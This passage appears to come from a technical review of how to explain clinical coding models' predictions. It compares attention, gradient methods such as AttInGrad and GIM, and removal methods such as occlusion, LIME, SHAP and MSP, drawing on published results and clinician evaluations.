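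Multiplying the two scores can also hide a real influence. The gradient score of 0.30 for "amiodarone" could mean that the model relies heavily on the drug name, and its attention weight could be low only because the encoder moved the information to another position. AttInGrad would then give the word a low score, and a reviewer could miss the model's unsound reliance on it. The formula doesn't show how often this happens, but someone checking a model for reliance on drug names should probably look at the gradient scores separately.

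Serrano and Smith had earlier combined attention with gradients in general text classification, multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. They then removed tokens in order of importance to see how soon the model's decision flipped. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that the combined score predicted which words mattered better than attention alone did. AttInGrad instead uses the gradient at the input token, so it accounts for the encoder as well as the last layer.

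### The dispute over attention as explanation

Attention was already disputed as an explanation when researchers began to compare these methods on coding. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should broadly agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested both ideas on a range of language tasks. Two used discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, one to recognise whether the hospital had assigned a diabetes code and the other to tell acute from chronic anaemia.

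To test agreement, they ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Their main model used a recurrent encoder, which reads the text in both directions, mixing information between positions. Its average tau was about 0.41 for diabetes and 0.47 for anaemia. With a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the figures rose to 0.75 and 0.77. This is good evidence that mixing weakens the link between an attention weight and the word it is assigned to.

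For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the encoded text fixed and changed the attention weights. They first shuffled the weights at random, then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. They often found very different weights that met this limit. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", but substitute weights emphasising "was" gave the same prediction. They concluded that presenting highlighted attention as the reason for an output is misleading.

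Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, disputed that conclusion. Sarah Wiegreffe had earlier co-written the CAML paper, which offered attention as an explanation for codes. They objected that a trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the network, so choosing weights separately for each document doesn't show that a trained model would produce them. They also argued that "existence does not entail exclusivity", meaning that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

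They backed this up with experiments on some of the same tasks:

- They fixed all the weights to be equal, to see whether attention mattered at all. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia, but hardly moved on two sets of news articles. A task where attention isn't needed can't settle whether attention explains anything.
- They gave the trained weights to a simpler model that saw each word without its context. For diabetes, this model reached an F1 of 0.753, against 0.699 when it learned its own weights and 0.404 with equal weights. The original weights therefore tended to fall on words that were informative in themselves.
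- They trained whole models to match the original predictions while attending as differently as possible. For diabetes, one such model kept an F1 of 0.775 with clearly different weights. When the simpler model used weights from a diabetes model trained in this way, its F1 was only 0.503.

The last experiment partly supports both sides. A complete model can reach the same predictions with different attention weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this is a reason for caution for anyone who wants a single true, faithful explanation from them. But the substitute weights were mostly worse at identifying the informative words, which suggests that ordinary training doesn't place attention arbitrarily.

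Both papers report an exception that is their most relevant result for clinical coding. When a summary had the diabetes code, changing the attention weights usually changed the prediction, and it was hard to find different weights that gave the same prediction. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words indicate diabetes so strongly that the model depends on them. Codes that a reviewer has to check are also positive predictions, so attention may be a more reliable explanation in coding than in film reviews. However, both papers' conclusions are based on recurrent models making one yes-or-no decision, and PLM-ICD's transformer may spread information more freely between words.

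Researchers still use attention as a partial explanation of a model's predictions. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses the weights over sentences in a legal case to help explain which statutes the model predicts, then tests those weights by removing the highest-weighted sentences and checking whether the prediction changes.

### A comparison on discharge summaries

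Edin and colleagues (2024) tested these methods on a modified version of PLM-ICD, a full coding model. The original sometimes crashed during training because of numerical overflow, so they replaced its label-wise attention with standard cross-attention, which still gives each code its own weights over the tokens. The modified version had a slightly higher micro-F1 on MIMIC-III, 60.0 against 59.5.

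They trained the model in five ways: ordinary training on documents and codes, training that also used the evidence spans from MDACE, and three forms of robust training meant to make the model less dependent on irrelevant words. They repeated each kind of training ten times with different random seeds, which set the model's starting values and the order of the training data, producing 50 models. They tested these on 61 discharge summaries from MDACE.

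For plausibility, they compared the highlighted tokens with the tokens that coders had marked. A token counted as highlighted if its score exceeded a threshold, which they chose for each model and method to give the best F1 on separate validation documents. For faithfulness, they used comprehensiveness (higher is better) and sufficiency (lower is better). The table gives averages over the ten seeds, with the standard deviation of F1:

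| Training | Scoring method | F1 against marked evidence, % | Codes with no highlight, % | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random scores | 0.4 ± 0.1 | 64.7 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary | Attention | 36.6 ± 5.3 | 21.1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Ordinary | Attention times its own gradient | 34.8 ± 5.0 | 16.0 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Ordinary | Attention rollout | 3.1 ± 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
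| Ordinary | Input times gradient | 31.6 ± 1.2 | 9.5 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Ordinary | Integrated gradients | 31.9 ± 3.2 | 5.2 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Ordinary | DeepLIFT | 31.2 ± 1.5 | 9.1 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary | AttInGrad | 41.5 ± 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| With evidence spans | Attention | 42.2 ± 3.7 | 13.5 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| With evidence spans | AttInGrad | 43.0 ± 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.86 | 0.34 |

AttInGrad agreed with the coders better than any other method on the ordinary model. It scored within a point of attention trained on evidence spans, but needed no marked evidence in training. It also nearly eliminated the cases where attention highlighted nothing, which coders may notice more than the better agreement. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did about as well as plain input times gradient, so their added complexity brought no clear benefit here.

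Edin and colleagues describe AttInGrad as more faithful than attention, and both faithfulness measures support that, but its advantage over the three gradient methods depends on the measure. AttInGrad had the best comprehensiveness, so masking its top tokens lowered the probability most. The gradient methods had better sufficiency, so they left fewer important tokens near the bottom of the ranking. This is consistent with the concern that multiplying by attention can rank an important token too low.

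An F1 of 41.5 means that a coder had also marked roughly four in ten of the highlighted tokens, and that the highlights covered roughly four in ten of the tokens the coder marked. The score is low partly because it penalises a tool for highlighting only "fibrillation" when the coder marked "atrial fibrillation". Beckh and colleagues reran two of the 50 models with AttInGrad and counted looser matches. The better one, which had been trained on evidence spans, highlighted at least one marked token in roughly 80% of cases. They had picked the best run of its kind, so an average run would probably do somewhat worse.

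The scores also depend on whether the model got the code right. With ordinary training, AttInGrad's F1 was 43.9 for codes the model correctly predicted and 35.7 for codes it missed. Attention scored 39.6 and 27.7, and it highlighted nothing for 47% of the missed codes. A reviewer sees only proposed codes, so the higher figures are closer to what a reviewer would experience. Reviewers most need reliable explanations for codes the model wrongly proposed, but the comparison can't cover these because the coders marked no evidence for them.

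### Punctuation and random seeds

Edin and colleagues looked for the cause of attention's failures and found that its top tokens often contained no letters or digits. These tokens were commas, asterisks, line breaks and leftovers from the way the model splits up text. Such tokens made up 32.2% of the test documents but only 5.8% of the marked evidence.

This happened much more often in some training runs than in others. Among the ten ordinary models, those with more of these tokens in their top five had much worse explanations. For attention and AttInGrad, the correlations with both F1 and comprehensiveness were between −0.7 and −0.9. For input times gradient, the correlation was −0.5 with F1 and zero with comprehensiveness.

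They hypothesise that, as in the line-break example, the encoder stores information about its surroundings in tokens that carry little meaning, and the last layer reads it from there. Training rewards correct codes regardless of where this information is stored, so each run can settle on different tokens. This would explain why attention was less stable than input times gradient, with a standard deviation in F1 across seeds of 5.3 points compared with 1.2. It would also explain why two models that code equally well can give such different highlights.

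When Edin and colleagues set the scores of all punctuation tokens to zero, attention's F1 rose from 36.5 to 40.2 and AttInGrad's from 41.5 to 42.4, while input times gradient barely changed. The gap between attention and AttInGrad shrank from 5.0 points to 2.2, so more than half of AttInGrad's advantage seems to come from suppressing punctuation. The rest, as they point out, must have another source. This filter makes highlights easier to read, but it doesn't recover the words whose information the model stored in the punctuation tokens.

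A hospital normally uses one trained model, not the average of ten. The standard deviation is 5.3, so two runs of the same training could easily differ by more than the five points that separate attention from AttInGrad in the table. A simple precaution would be to count how many of each run's top-scoring tokens are punctuation before choosing one. This requires no marked evidence, and the correlations, which are based on only ten runs, suggest that it would identify the worst runs.

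### Training attention on evidence spans

Cheng and colleagues introduced attention training together with MDACE, using a convolutional coding model called EffectiveCAN. The method trains the model both to predict the right codes and to bring its attention weights for each code close to the text that a coder marked. The penalty for a mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of weights is from another. If a coder had marked "atrial fibrillation" for I48.91, training would shift the weights for that code towards those two words.

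With this training, the F1 of attention in Edin and colleagues' study rose from 36.6 to 42.2. They think the training mainly corrected where the attention weights fall, much as AttInGrad does afterwards by multiplication, and they doubt that the model learned to use better evidence. If it had come to rely on different words, the gradient methods' scores should have changed too, but they hardly moved: input times gradient went from 31.6 to 32.0, integrated gradients from 31.9 to 32.2, and DeepLIFT from 31.2 to 31.3. Accuracy in predicting codes didn't improve either.

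If they are right, the training makes the highlights look more like a coder's without making the model reason more like one. The sufficiency of attention worsened from 0.29 to 0.42, though Edin and colleagues warn that a closely related faithfulness measure is unsuitable for comparing different models. A hospital that adopted the method would also have to pay for annotations. Four professional coders took two months to annotate MDACE, and a different code system, or a new version of the same one, would need its own annotations. On these results, AttInGrad gives nearly the same plausibility on an ordinary model and needs only a gradient calculation.

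### Robust training and its uncertain benefit

Edin and colleagues hoped to improve explanations by changing the model as well as the scoring method. If a model ignores irrelevant words, its explanations should highlight fewer of them, and similar training had produced more plausible explanations of image classifiers. They tried three ways of training such a model.

Input gradient regularisation penalises the model for being sensitive to small changes in the input. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary prediction error and $X$ stands for all the token vectors, training minimises

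$$\mathcal{L} + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_X \mathcal{L} \right\rVert_2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Projected gradient descent looks for the small amount of noise in the token vectors that damages the predictions most, then trains the model to code correctly despite it. Token masking first hides around 90% of the input, keeping only a small part that is enough to preserve the model's predictions, and then trains a copy of the model to give the same answers with and without the mask.

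Regularisation and token masking slightly improved gradient explanations, raising the F1 of input times gradient from 31.6 to 33.0 and 33.1 respectively, while projected gradient descent left it at 31.4. AttInGrad improved even less, from 41.5 to 41.9 with token masking. The results support the study's main claim that AttInGrad with token masking matches attention trained on evidence spans. But AttInGrad on the ordinary model already comes close, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the scoring method rather than token masking.

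A larger test shows how much the ranking of training methods depends on chance. Edin and colleagues retrained the four versions that don't need evidence spans, leaving out all MDACE documents so that they could test on 242 summaries. On the small test set, projected gradient descent had been the worst of the four for attention, with an F1 of 35.4 and a standard deviation of 8.3. On the larger set it reached 37.7, ahead of ordinary training at 36.4, with a standard deviation of 1.1. They attributed a similar jump for regularisation to luck, because none of its ten new runs was a bad one.

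They also couldn't establish why robust training helped where it did. If the robust models relied on fewer words, their attribution scores should have been concentrated on fewer tokens. But the entropy of the scores, which measures how widely they are spread, was almost identical for all the models compared. They considered this inconclusive because other changes in the scores might have cancelled the effect. To check which words a model relied on, they would have needed a perfect attribution method, which is what they were trying to develop. They suggest that techniques designed for images may suit text less well. For projected gradient descent, a simpler reason may be that their search for the best settings ended with noise of at most 0.00001 in any number of a token's vector, which is perhaps too little to change what the model learns.

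All of these results come from one hospital and one type of model. Edin and colleagues caution that attention and AttInGrad may behave differently in other architectures, particularly those with several attention heads in the final layer.

### Later methods

Edin and colleagues recommended methods that account for all the layers, because much of the trouble seems to come from mixing in the encoder. Attention rollout does this and failed badly on coding, but more careful methods have appeared since, including Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), which Edin, Christensen and colleagues presented in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025). GIM is mainly meant to find which internal components of a language model produce a given behaviour, but it can also score input tokens.

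GIM addresses an effect that matters for discharge summaries, where the same diagnosis often appears several times. Attention weights have to add up to one. If two positions hold similar information and the model attends less to one of them, most of the lost weight moves to the other and the output barely changes. Edin, Christensen and colleagues call this attention self-repair. Let $a_n$ be the score that the softmax turns into the weight $\alpha_n$, let $z$ be the model's output before it becomes a probability, and let $g_n$ be the effect on $z$ of a little more weight at position $n$. Then

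$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_n} = \alpha_n \sum_{m \neq n} \alpha_m \,(g_n - g_m)$$

Two positions with the same $g$ contribute nothing to each other's gradient. In the CAML example, repeating the diagnosis therefore lowers the gradient at each mention, even though it strengthens the evidence for the code. The gradient for the attention score of one "fibrillation" is about 0.15, but it would be about 0.39 if the summary mentioned the condition only once.

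GIM makes three changes to the backward calculation:

- It flattens the attention weights, so that the gradient better reflects what would happen if several attention scores changed together.
- It treats the scaling factor in each normalisation layer as fixed. Otherwise, when one component shrinks, the layer enlarges all the others and hides the loss.
- It halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the same input. Suppose an input of 3 feeds two factors, 3 × 4 = 12 and 3 × 5 = 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero removes 180, but the ordinary gradient estimate is 360.

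Edin, Christensen and colleagues tested GIM on seven language models of one to nine billion parameters. It was more faithful than input times gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT in nearly all cases. On a question-answering task with a small Llama model, for example, GIM's comprehensiveness was 0.69, while the other three scored between 0.18 and 0.26. AttnLRP, which also modifies the backward calculation, came closest to GIM. It scored 0.66 in this test and beat GIM in several other comparisons. Removing GIM's correction for self-repair lowered its comprehensiveness in this test only to 0.68, while removing the fixed normalisation lowered it to 0.36.

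The six datasets in these token-scoring tests cover question answering, fact checking, sentiment and hate speech, but not clinical coding. The tests also did not include AttInGrad. The results are a reason to try GIM on coding models, but they don't show that it would find better evidence for a code than AttInGrad does. A direct comparison looks feasible because the source code for both methods and the trained coding models from the 2024 study are public.

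## Scoring text by removing it

Occlusion hides part of the summary, runs the model again and measures how far the probability of the code falls. It needs no access to the model's internal calculations, so it works on a commercial tool that returns only codes and probabilities. Each run gives a probability for every code in the list, so one set of removals can explain all of a patient's codes, whereas gradients need a separate backward calculation for each code. Occlusion scores also keep the sign that the gradient scores lose. If hiding the "No" in "No hypertension" raises the probability of I10, the word gets a negative score.

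### Hiding one piece at a time

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the unit to hide, such as a token, a phrase, a sentence or a section.
2. Choose what to put in its place.
3. Run the model on the altered text.
4. Record the fall in the code's probability, restore the text and move on to the next unit.

If $x$ is the full summary and $u$ is the hidden unit, the score is

$$\text{occlusion}(u) = p(x) - p(x \setminus u)$$

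This is the same subtraction as in comprehensiveness, applied to one unit at a time.

Single tokens are often too small to remove on their own. If a tool hides "fibrillation" but leaves "atrial", the model can probably guess the rest. Scoring a word apart from its neighbours can also mislead. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from sentiment analysis. Hiding "interesting" in "not interesting" makes the text less negative, so occlusion counts "interesting" as a negative word. A whole section is usually too large. Hiding the discharge medications could show that the list mattered, but not whether the model used the heart drug or the antibiotic. Sentences are a reasonable compromise for the invented summary, which has seven and so needs only seven extra runs.

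The score can also depend on what replaces the removed phrase. Deleting the phrase moves all the text after it. PLM-ICD reads the summary in segments of 128 tokens, so a deletion would change where every later segment starts, and that alone could shift the probability. Most tools therefore overwrite the phrase with mask or padding tokens, which keep everything else in place. No doctor would write the resulting text, however, and the model may react to that as well as to the missing words.

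Jin and colleagues also wanted a phrase's score to depend less on the words around it. Their method, Sampling and Occlusion (SOC), uses a language model to generate alternative neighbouring words. For each alternative, it measures the effect of hiding the phrase, then averages the results:

$$\text{SOC}(u) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{c \in \mathcal{S}} \big[ s(x_c) - s(x_c \setminus u) \big]$$

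Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of sampled neighbourhoods, $x_c$ is the text with neighbourhood $c$ in place of the original one, and $s$ is the model's output before it is converted to a probability. For a transformer trained to classify film reviews by sentiment, SOC's phrase scores correlated at 0.66 with human ratings, compared with 0.41 for plain occlusion.

### When the summary states the diagnosis twice

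Discharge summaries repeat themselves, and this causes trouble for any method that hides one thing at a time. Suppose a new model, which relies less on amiodarone than the earlier examples did, gives these probabilities for I48.91:

| Mentions of atrial fibrillation left in the summary | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 |
| Only the first | 0.88 |
| Only the second | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0.20 |

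Hiding either mention lowers the probability by 0.02, so each one gets a score of 0.02. Hiding both lowers it by 0.70. A tool that ranked text by single removals could easily place a drug name or a stray heading above the diagnosis, even though the prediction depends almost entirely on the diagnosis. Plain gradients failed in much the same way on the toy model with a capped output.

SOC doesn't solve this problem, because it changes the words next to the phrase but leaves the other mention, several lines away, in place. Jin and colleagues assumed that words seldom interact with distant words, which is more plausible for a film review than for a hospital record. But they suggested that Shapley values could help when evidence elsewhere in a longer text already saturates the prediction.

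Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. For text, imagine starting with all the units hidden and revealing them one by one in a random order. Each unit gets credit for the rise in probability when it appears, and its Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders. In the example, treat the two mentions as the only players and leave the rest of the summary visible. Whichever mention appears first raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.88 and earns 0.68. The other raises it from 0.88 to 0.90 and earns 0.02. Each mention comes first in half the orders, so its value is

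$$\frac{0.68 + 0.02}{2} = 0.35$$

The two values add up to 0.70, the full effect of hiding both. For a set $U$ of $n$ units, the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq U \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!} \big[ p(S \cup \{i\}) - p(S) \big]$$

where $p(S)$ is the probability when only the units in $S$ are visible. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in $S$ appear before unit $i$.

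Both 0.02 and 0.35 are valid. 0.02 is the correct estimate of what would happen if the doctor had left out one of the mentions, but 0.35 is more useful to a reviewer looking for the text that the prediction depends on.

### LIME, KernelSHAP and the cost of long records

Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every combination of units. Scoring the seven sentences of the invented summary takes $2^7 = 128$ runs, which is feasible. Scoring its 80 or so tokens would take more than $10^{24}$ runs, and real summaries are about twenty times longer. Practical methods therefore estimate the scores from a sample of combinations.

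LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) hides random sets of tokens, runs the model on each altered text and fits a linear regression to the results. Let $z_{k,i}$ be 1 if altered text $k$ still contains token $i$ and 0 if not. LIME looks for the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_k \pi_k \Big( p(z_k) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_{k,i} \Big)^2$$

and uses $w_i$ as the score of token $i$. The factor $\pi_k$ gives more influence to altered texts that are closer to the original. This choice affects repeated mentions. If all four rows of the table above count equally, the regression gives each mention a weight of 0.35. If the row with neither mention counts for almost nothing, because it is furthest from the original, the weights drop towards 0.02. KernelSHAP uses the same regression but chooses the factors so that the weights approximate Shapley values.

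A regression needs enough data to determine its weights, and a discharge summary has thousands of tokens. Edin and colleagues needed around 45 minutes on an A100, a powerful data-centre processor, to explain a single record with LIME and KernelSHAP. At that rate, their 61 test summaries would take nearly two days for one model, and all 50 of their models would take more than three months. They therefore tested the removal methods on only one ordinarily trained model. The table compares the highlighted tokens with those that coders had marked, in percent:

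| Scoring method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Codes with no highlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 37.7 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 14.8 |
| Input times gradient | 32.8 | 29.8 | 31.3 | 12.5 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 | 38.5 | 39.9 | 2.6 |
| Occlusion of single tokens | 40.2 | 27.8 | 32.9 | 11.3 |
| LIME | 33.3 | 39.5 | 36.1 | 0.3 |
| KernelSHAP | 24.7 | 19.0 | 21.5 | 29.9 |

On this model, the extra computation didn't improve agreement with coders. LIME did better than input times gradient and almost always highlighted something, but AttInGrad had a higher F1 and takes far less computation. Occlusion was precise but missed a lot, as one would expect if it gives low scores to repeated diagnoses. KernelSHAP is harder to judge because it had the lowest F1 but the best area under the precision-recall curve. That measure covers all thresholds instead of one, so KernelSHAP's threshold may have been a poor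 fit. With a single model, small differences in this table could be chance. Edin and colleagues didn't measure the faithfulness of the three removal methods, though one might expect them to do well on it.

Running the model fewer times reduces the computation these methods need but makes them less reliable. In *Evaluation of LIME and SHAP in Explaining Automatic ICD-10 Classifications*, Dolk, Davidsen and colleagues (2022) applied both methods to a model that codes Swedish discharge summaries. Limited computing power restricted LIME to 100 altered texts per summary, so any summary with more than 100 different words has more unknown weights than data points. Many sets of weights would fit equally well, and the one LIME returns depends partly on its bias toward simple answers. Eight medical experts rated SHAP's explanations higher than LIME's, but LIME might have done better with more altered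 texts.

Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, found other weaknesses when they used LIME on a model that predicts whether kidney-stone patients will have a long hospital stay. They collected LIME's top ten tokens from each of 20 discharge summaries, and the most frequent included underscores, numbers and words such as "and" and "Your". They also counted "no" as uninformative, which seems harsh, since "no" can reverse a diagnosis. Removing the top one or two tokens usually lowered the model's confidence sharply, but there was little further effect after the third or fourth, so a reviewer who saw all ten would probably read too much into the rest. Miok and colleagues also warn that LIME can give different answers on repeated runs because it randomly chooses which combinations of tokens to remove, though they didn't measure how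 much the answers vary.

### The Masked Sampling Procedure

Stremmel, Hill and colleagues introduced the Masked Sampling Procedure (MSP) in *Extend and Explain* (2022). MSP also hides many pieces of text at once, but it compares averages instead of fitting a regression. They designed it for Big Bird, a transformer they had extended to read up to 32,768 tokens. Big Bird handles such long texts by letting each token attend to only some of the others, which makes its attention weights even harder to interpret.

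MSP divides the document into blocks, ten tokens long in their experiments. In each run it masks every block independently with probability $P$, gives the altered text to the model and records $\Delta$, the fall in each code's probability compared with the full text. After many runs, the score of block $b$ is the average fall in the runs that masked it minus the average fall in the runs that kept it:

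$$\text{MSP}(b) = \overline{\Delta}_{b\ \text{masked}} - \overline{\Delta}_{b\ \text{kept}}$$

The other blocks are equally likely to disappear in both groups of runs, so their effects should roughly cancel out.

A significance test then checks whether a high score could be luck. It uses a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the recorded results to see how much an average varies by chance. A small p-value means randomly chosen blocks would rarely score as high as this one. That is evidence that the model responds to the block, but the test doesn't measure whether the block makes medical sense.

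The masking rate $P$ decides how well MSP handles repeated mentions. Suppose the two mentions of atrial fibrillation are in different blocks and no other text affects the prediction. Masking one mention costs 0.02 if the other is visible and 0.68 if it isn't. The other mention is hidden in a share $P$ of the runs, so each mention's expected score is

$$0.02\,(1-P) + 0.68\,P$$

At a masking rate of 10% this is 0.018 + 0.068 = 0.086. At 50% it is 0.01 + 0.34 = 0.35, the same as the Shapley value. That match is special to two mentions. Suppose a third mention raised the probability only slightly, so that the model gave 0.90 with three mentions, 0.89 with two, 0.88 with one and 0.20 with none:

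| Method | Score of each mention, two mentions | Score of each mention, three mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Single removal | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| MSP, 10% masked | 0.086 | 0.017 |
| MSP, 50% masked | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Shapley value | 0.35 | 0.23 |

When a note mentions a diagnosis three times, masking 10% of the blocks at random is hardly better than removing one block at a time. All three mentions are masked together in only one run in a thousand on average, and Stremmel and colleagues used a thousand runs at the 10% masking rate in their main experiment. Whether the scores reflect the model's dependence on the diagnosis would depend on whether that one run occurred.

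This suggests using a high masking rate, but Stremmel and colleagues chose 10% after a small trial. One clinician judged 117 top-ranked blocks for each rate and found 35 informative at 10%, 27 at 30%, 26 at 50% and 10 at 90%, compared with 6 for randomly chosen blocks. Stremmel and colleagues suggest that lower rates isolate the effect of each block better, which is plausible because a model that sees only half a summary may behave erratically. Still, with only one reviewer, the difference between 35 blocks at 10% and 26 at 50% could be chance, and the trial doesn't show how the rates compare for diagnoses that a summary repeats.

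### Runs and hours

MSP's main practical advantage is that the number of runs doesn't depend on the document's length. Masking each block about $J$ times at a masking rate of $P$ takes $J/P$ runs, so 100 maskings per block take 1,000 runs at a rate of 10% and 200 at 50%. SOC examines each block separately, so it needs more runs for longer documents.

Stremmel and colleagues timed both methods on 20 discharge summaries:

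| Method | Average time per summary |
|---|---|
| SOC | 17.8 hours |
| MSP, 10% masked | 53 minutes |
| MSP, 50% masked | 11 minutes |

They describe MSP as up to 100 times faster than SOC, which is true at the 50% rate. At the 10% rate they used for their main clinical evaluation, it is about 20 times faster. Even 11 minutes is longer than the seven or eight a Scottish coder spends on a whole case, so a hospital would have to compute the explanations in advance, perhaps overnight.

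The time still rises with length, because each run takes longer on a longer text. At 10% masking, MSP took about 20 seconds for a document of 500 tokens and over six minutes for one of 1,000. A longer document also has more blocks, so with a fixed number of runs, some irrelevant block is more likely to rank near the top by chance.

The savings are larger for pairs of blocks. MSP needs $J/P^2$ runs to mask every pair together about $J$ times, or 10,000 runs at the 10% rate. Stremmel and colleagues estimate that SOC would need 100 million runs for a document of 1,000 tokens, but they seem to count every pair of tokens. Such a document has 100 ten-token blocks, which form 4,950 pairs. At 100 samples per pair, SOC would need about half a million runs, still about fifty times as many as MSP.

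They used this to look for interactions, meaning pairs whose joint score is greater than the sum of their separate scores. In 15 summaries they found many, often hundreds of tokens apart, and concluded that Big Bird combines information from distant parts of a record. The repeated-mention example suggests a simpler explanation for at least some of these pairs. Its two mentions have a joint score of 0.70 and separate scores that add up to 0.04, even though either mention is enough by itself. If the model needed both, removing either would have most of the effect of removing both, and the joint score would be less than the sum. A large joint score may therefore show that the record repeats itself, in which case a reviewer could treat the two passages as one piece of evidence.

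### The clinicians' review

Stremmel and colleagues asked two clinicians to judge text blocks chosen by MSP at the 10% rate, by SOC, and at random. The model was Big Bird, trained on MIMIC-III to predict the 50 most common codes. They ran MSP on the first 20 of 40 test summaries and SOC on the other 20, and took the five highest-scoring blocks for each code. They added an equal number of random blocks, then drew 400 block-diagnosis pairs for each of the three methods. Both clinicians independently judged whether the block in each of the 1,200 pairs was informative for making the diagnosis, without knowing which method had produced it.

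| Method | Informative, first clinician | Informative, second clinician |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72 of 400 (18.0%) | 75 of 400 (18.8%) |
| SOC | 41 of 400 (10.3%) | 45 of 400 (11.3%) |
| Random choice | 7 of 400 (1.8%) | 10 of 400 (2.5%) |

The clinicians agreed on 96% of the pairs. They rejected most blocks, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. MSP found about 1.7 times as many informative blocks as SOC, and its lead was clearest among the few highest-ranked blocks.

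The differences between the methods were statistically significant by the usual tests, but those tests assume that the 400 pairs are independent. The pairs are not fully independent, because up to five can concern the same code in the same summary, and all the pairs for a method come from 20 summaries. MSP and SOC were also applied to different patients' summaries, so some of the gap between them could come from one group having clearer notes or easier codes. Running both methods on the same summaries would have ruled this out. The advantage over random choice is too large for these problems to explain.

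An informative block isn't necessarily sound evidence for a code. In an initial review, clinicians had accepted these five blocks, all with p-values below 0.001. The last column applies the American coding rules:

| Block | Diagnosis | Score | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pneumonia patient being discharged o n maximal copd regimen including" | Pneumonia | 0.407 | Stated diagnosis |
| "lovenox bridge nstemi o n admission the patient had elevated" | A type of heart attack | 0.420 | Stated diagnosis, abbreviated |
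| "al likely improve as pna improves s p cabg complicated" | Previous coronary bypass | 0.207 | Stated history, abbreviated |
| "consulted amiodarone was held rhythm slowly began to recover she" | Atrial fibrillation | 0.186 | Indirect sign |
| "albuterol and ipra prn his acidosis slowly improved as did" | Acute respiratory failure | 0.282 | Indirect sign |

The fourth block is a real example of the problem in the invented summary. Stremmel and colleagues count amiodarone as informative because doctors mostly prescribe it for atrial fibrillation, but a coder couldn't assign the code from the drug name. So probably fewer than 18% of the top-ranked blocks would justify a code.

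### Why four in five top blocks looked uninformative

The score is low partly because MSP had to return five blocks for every code, even if the summary mentioned the condition only once. The clinicians accepted about 2% of the random blocks, and a summary of typical length has some 143 blocks, which suggests around three informative blocks per code. Even a perfect method working on a perfect model would then get only about three of its five blocks accepted, or 60%. This estimate rests on 17 favourable verdicts and could be well off, but 18% is clearly better than it looks against a maximum of 100%.

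A large gap still remains, and MSP may cause some of it. Masking 10% of the blocks gives low scores to diagnoses that appear several times, and random variation can lift an irrelevant block into the top five. Fixed blocks can also cut a phrase in half. The clinicians saw ten tokens at a time, stripped of most punctuation, and may have rejected some fragments they would have accepted in a full sentence.

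The model could equally be at fault. It may have learned to rely on template headings or one hospital's way of writing notes, and a faithful explanation would then consist of the kind of text that clinicians reject. Big Bird also performed much better on some codes than on others, with an average precision (where 1 is perfect) of 0.93 for atrial fibrillation but only 0.22 for unspecified anaemia. When a model gives a code a very low probability, masking text can't lower it much further, so the ranking of the blocks may be mostly noise.

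Suppose MSP ranks the heading "Discharge medications:" as the top block for I48.91. A clinician would call the heading uninformative whether or not the model relies on it. If the model relies on the stated diagnosis instead, MSP has ranked the heading first by accident and the explainer needs improvement. If the model does rely on the heading, MSP is correct and the model needs improvement.

All three methods explained the same model, so if the two groups of summaries were similar, SOC's lower score must be due to SOC. This shows that the choice of explainer matters. It doesn't show how many of the 328 MSP blocks rejected by the first clinician were blocks the model was really using. Testing that would require masking those blocks in new runs of the model and checking whether the probability falls again.

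## Checking highlighted text against clinicians and coders

Researchers check highlighted text against human judgement either by asking experts to rate it, as Stremmel and colleagues did with their masked blocks, or by using a program to compare it with evidence spans that people marked beforehand. Both procedures measure plausibility. Ratings take expert time for every new model, whereas evidence spans take a lot of work to produce but are easy to reuse. With either procedure, small choices in the set-up can affect the result as much as the quality of the highlights does.

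### Expert ratings

In a rating study, researchers sample codes and ask an expert whether the text that a method scored highest for each one explains the code. The answer can depend on how the question is worded, because a clinician might accept "amiodarone" as a clue to atrial fibrillation, while a coder should reject it as grounds for I48.91. Raters also need to see enough of the surrounding text, since someone shown only "hypertension" will miss the "No" in front of it.

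Raters shouldn't know which method chose a snippet, since they may favour the one they expect to win. Some snippets should be picked at random from the record, to show how often raters accept text chosen by chance. In Stremmel and colleagues' study, clinicians accepted about 2% of random blocks, so an acceptance rate of 18% was well above that baseline. It also helps to have at least two people rate the same snippets independently, because a single rater's acceptance rate may reflect that person's standards as much as the method.

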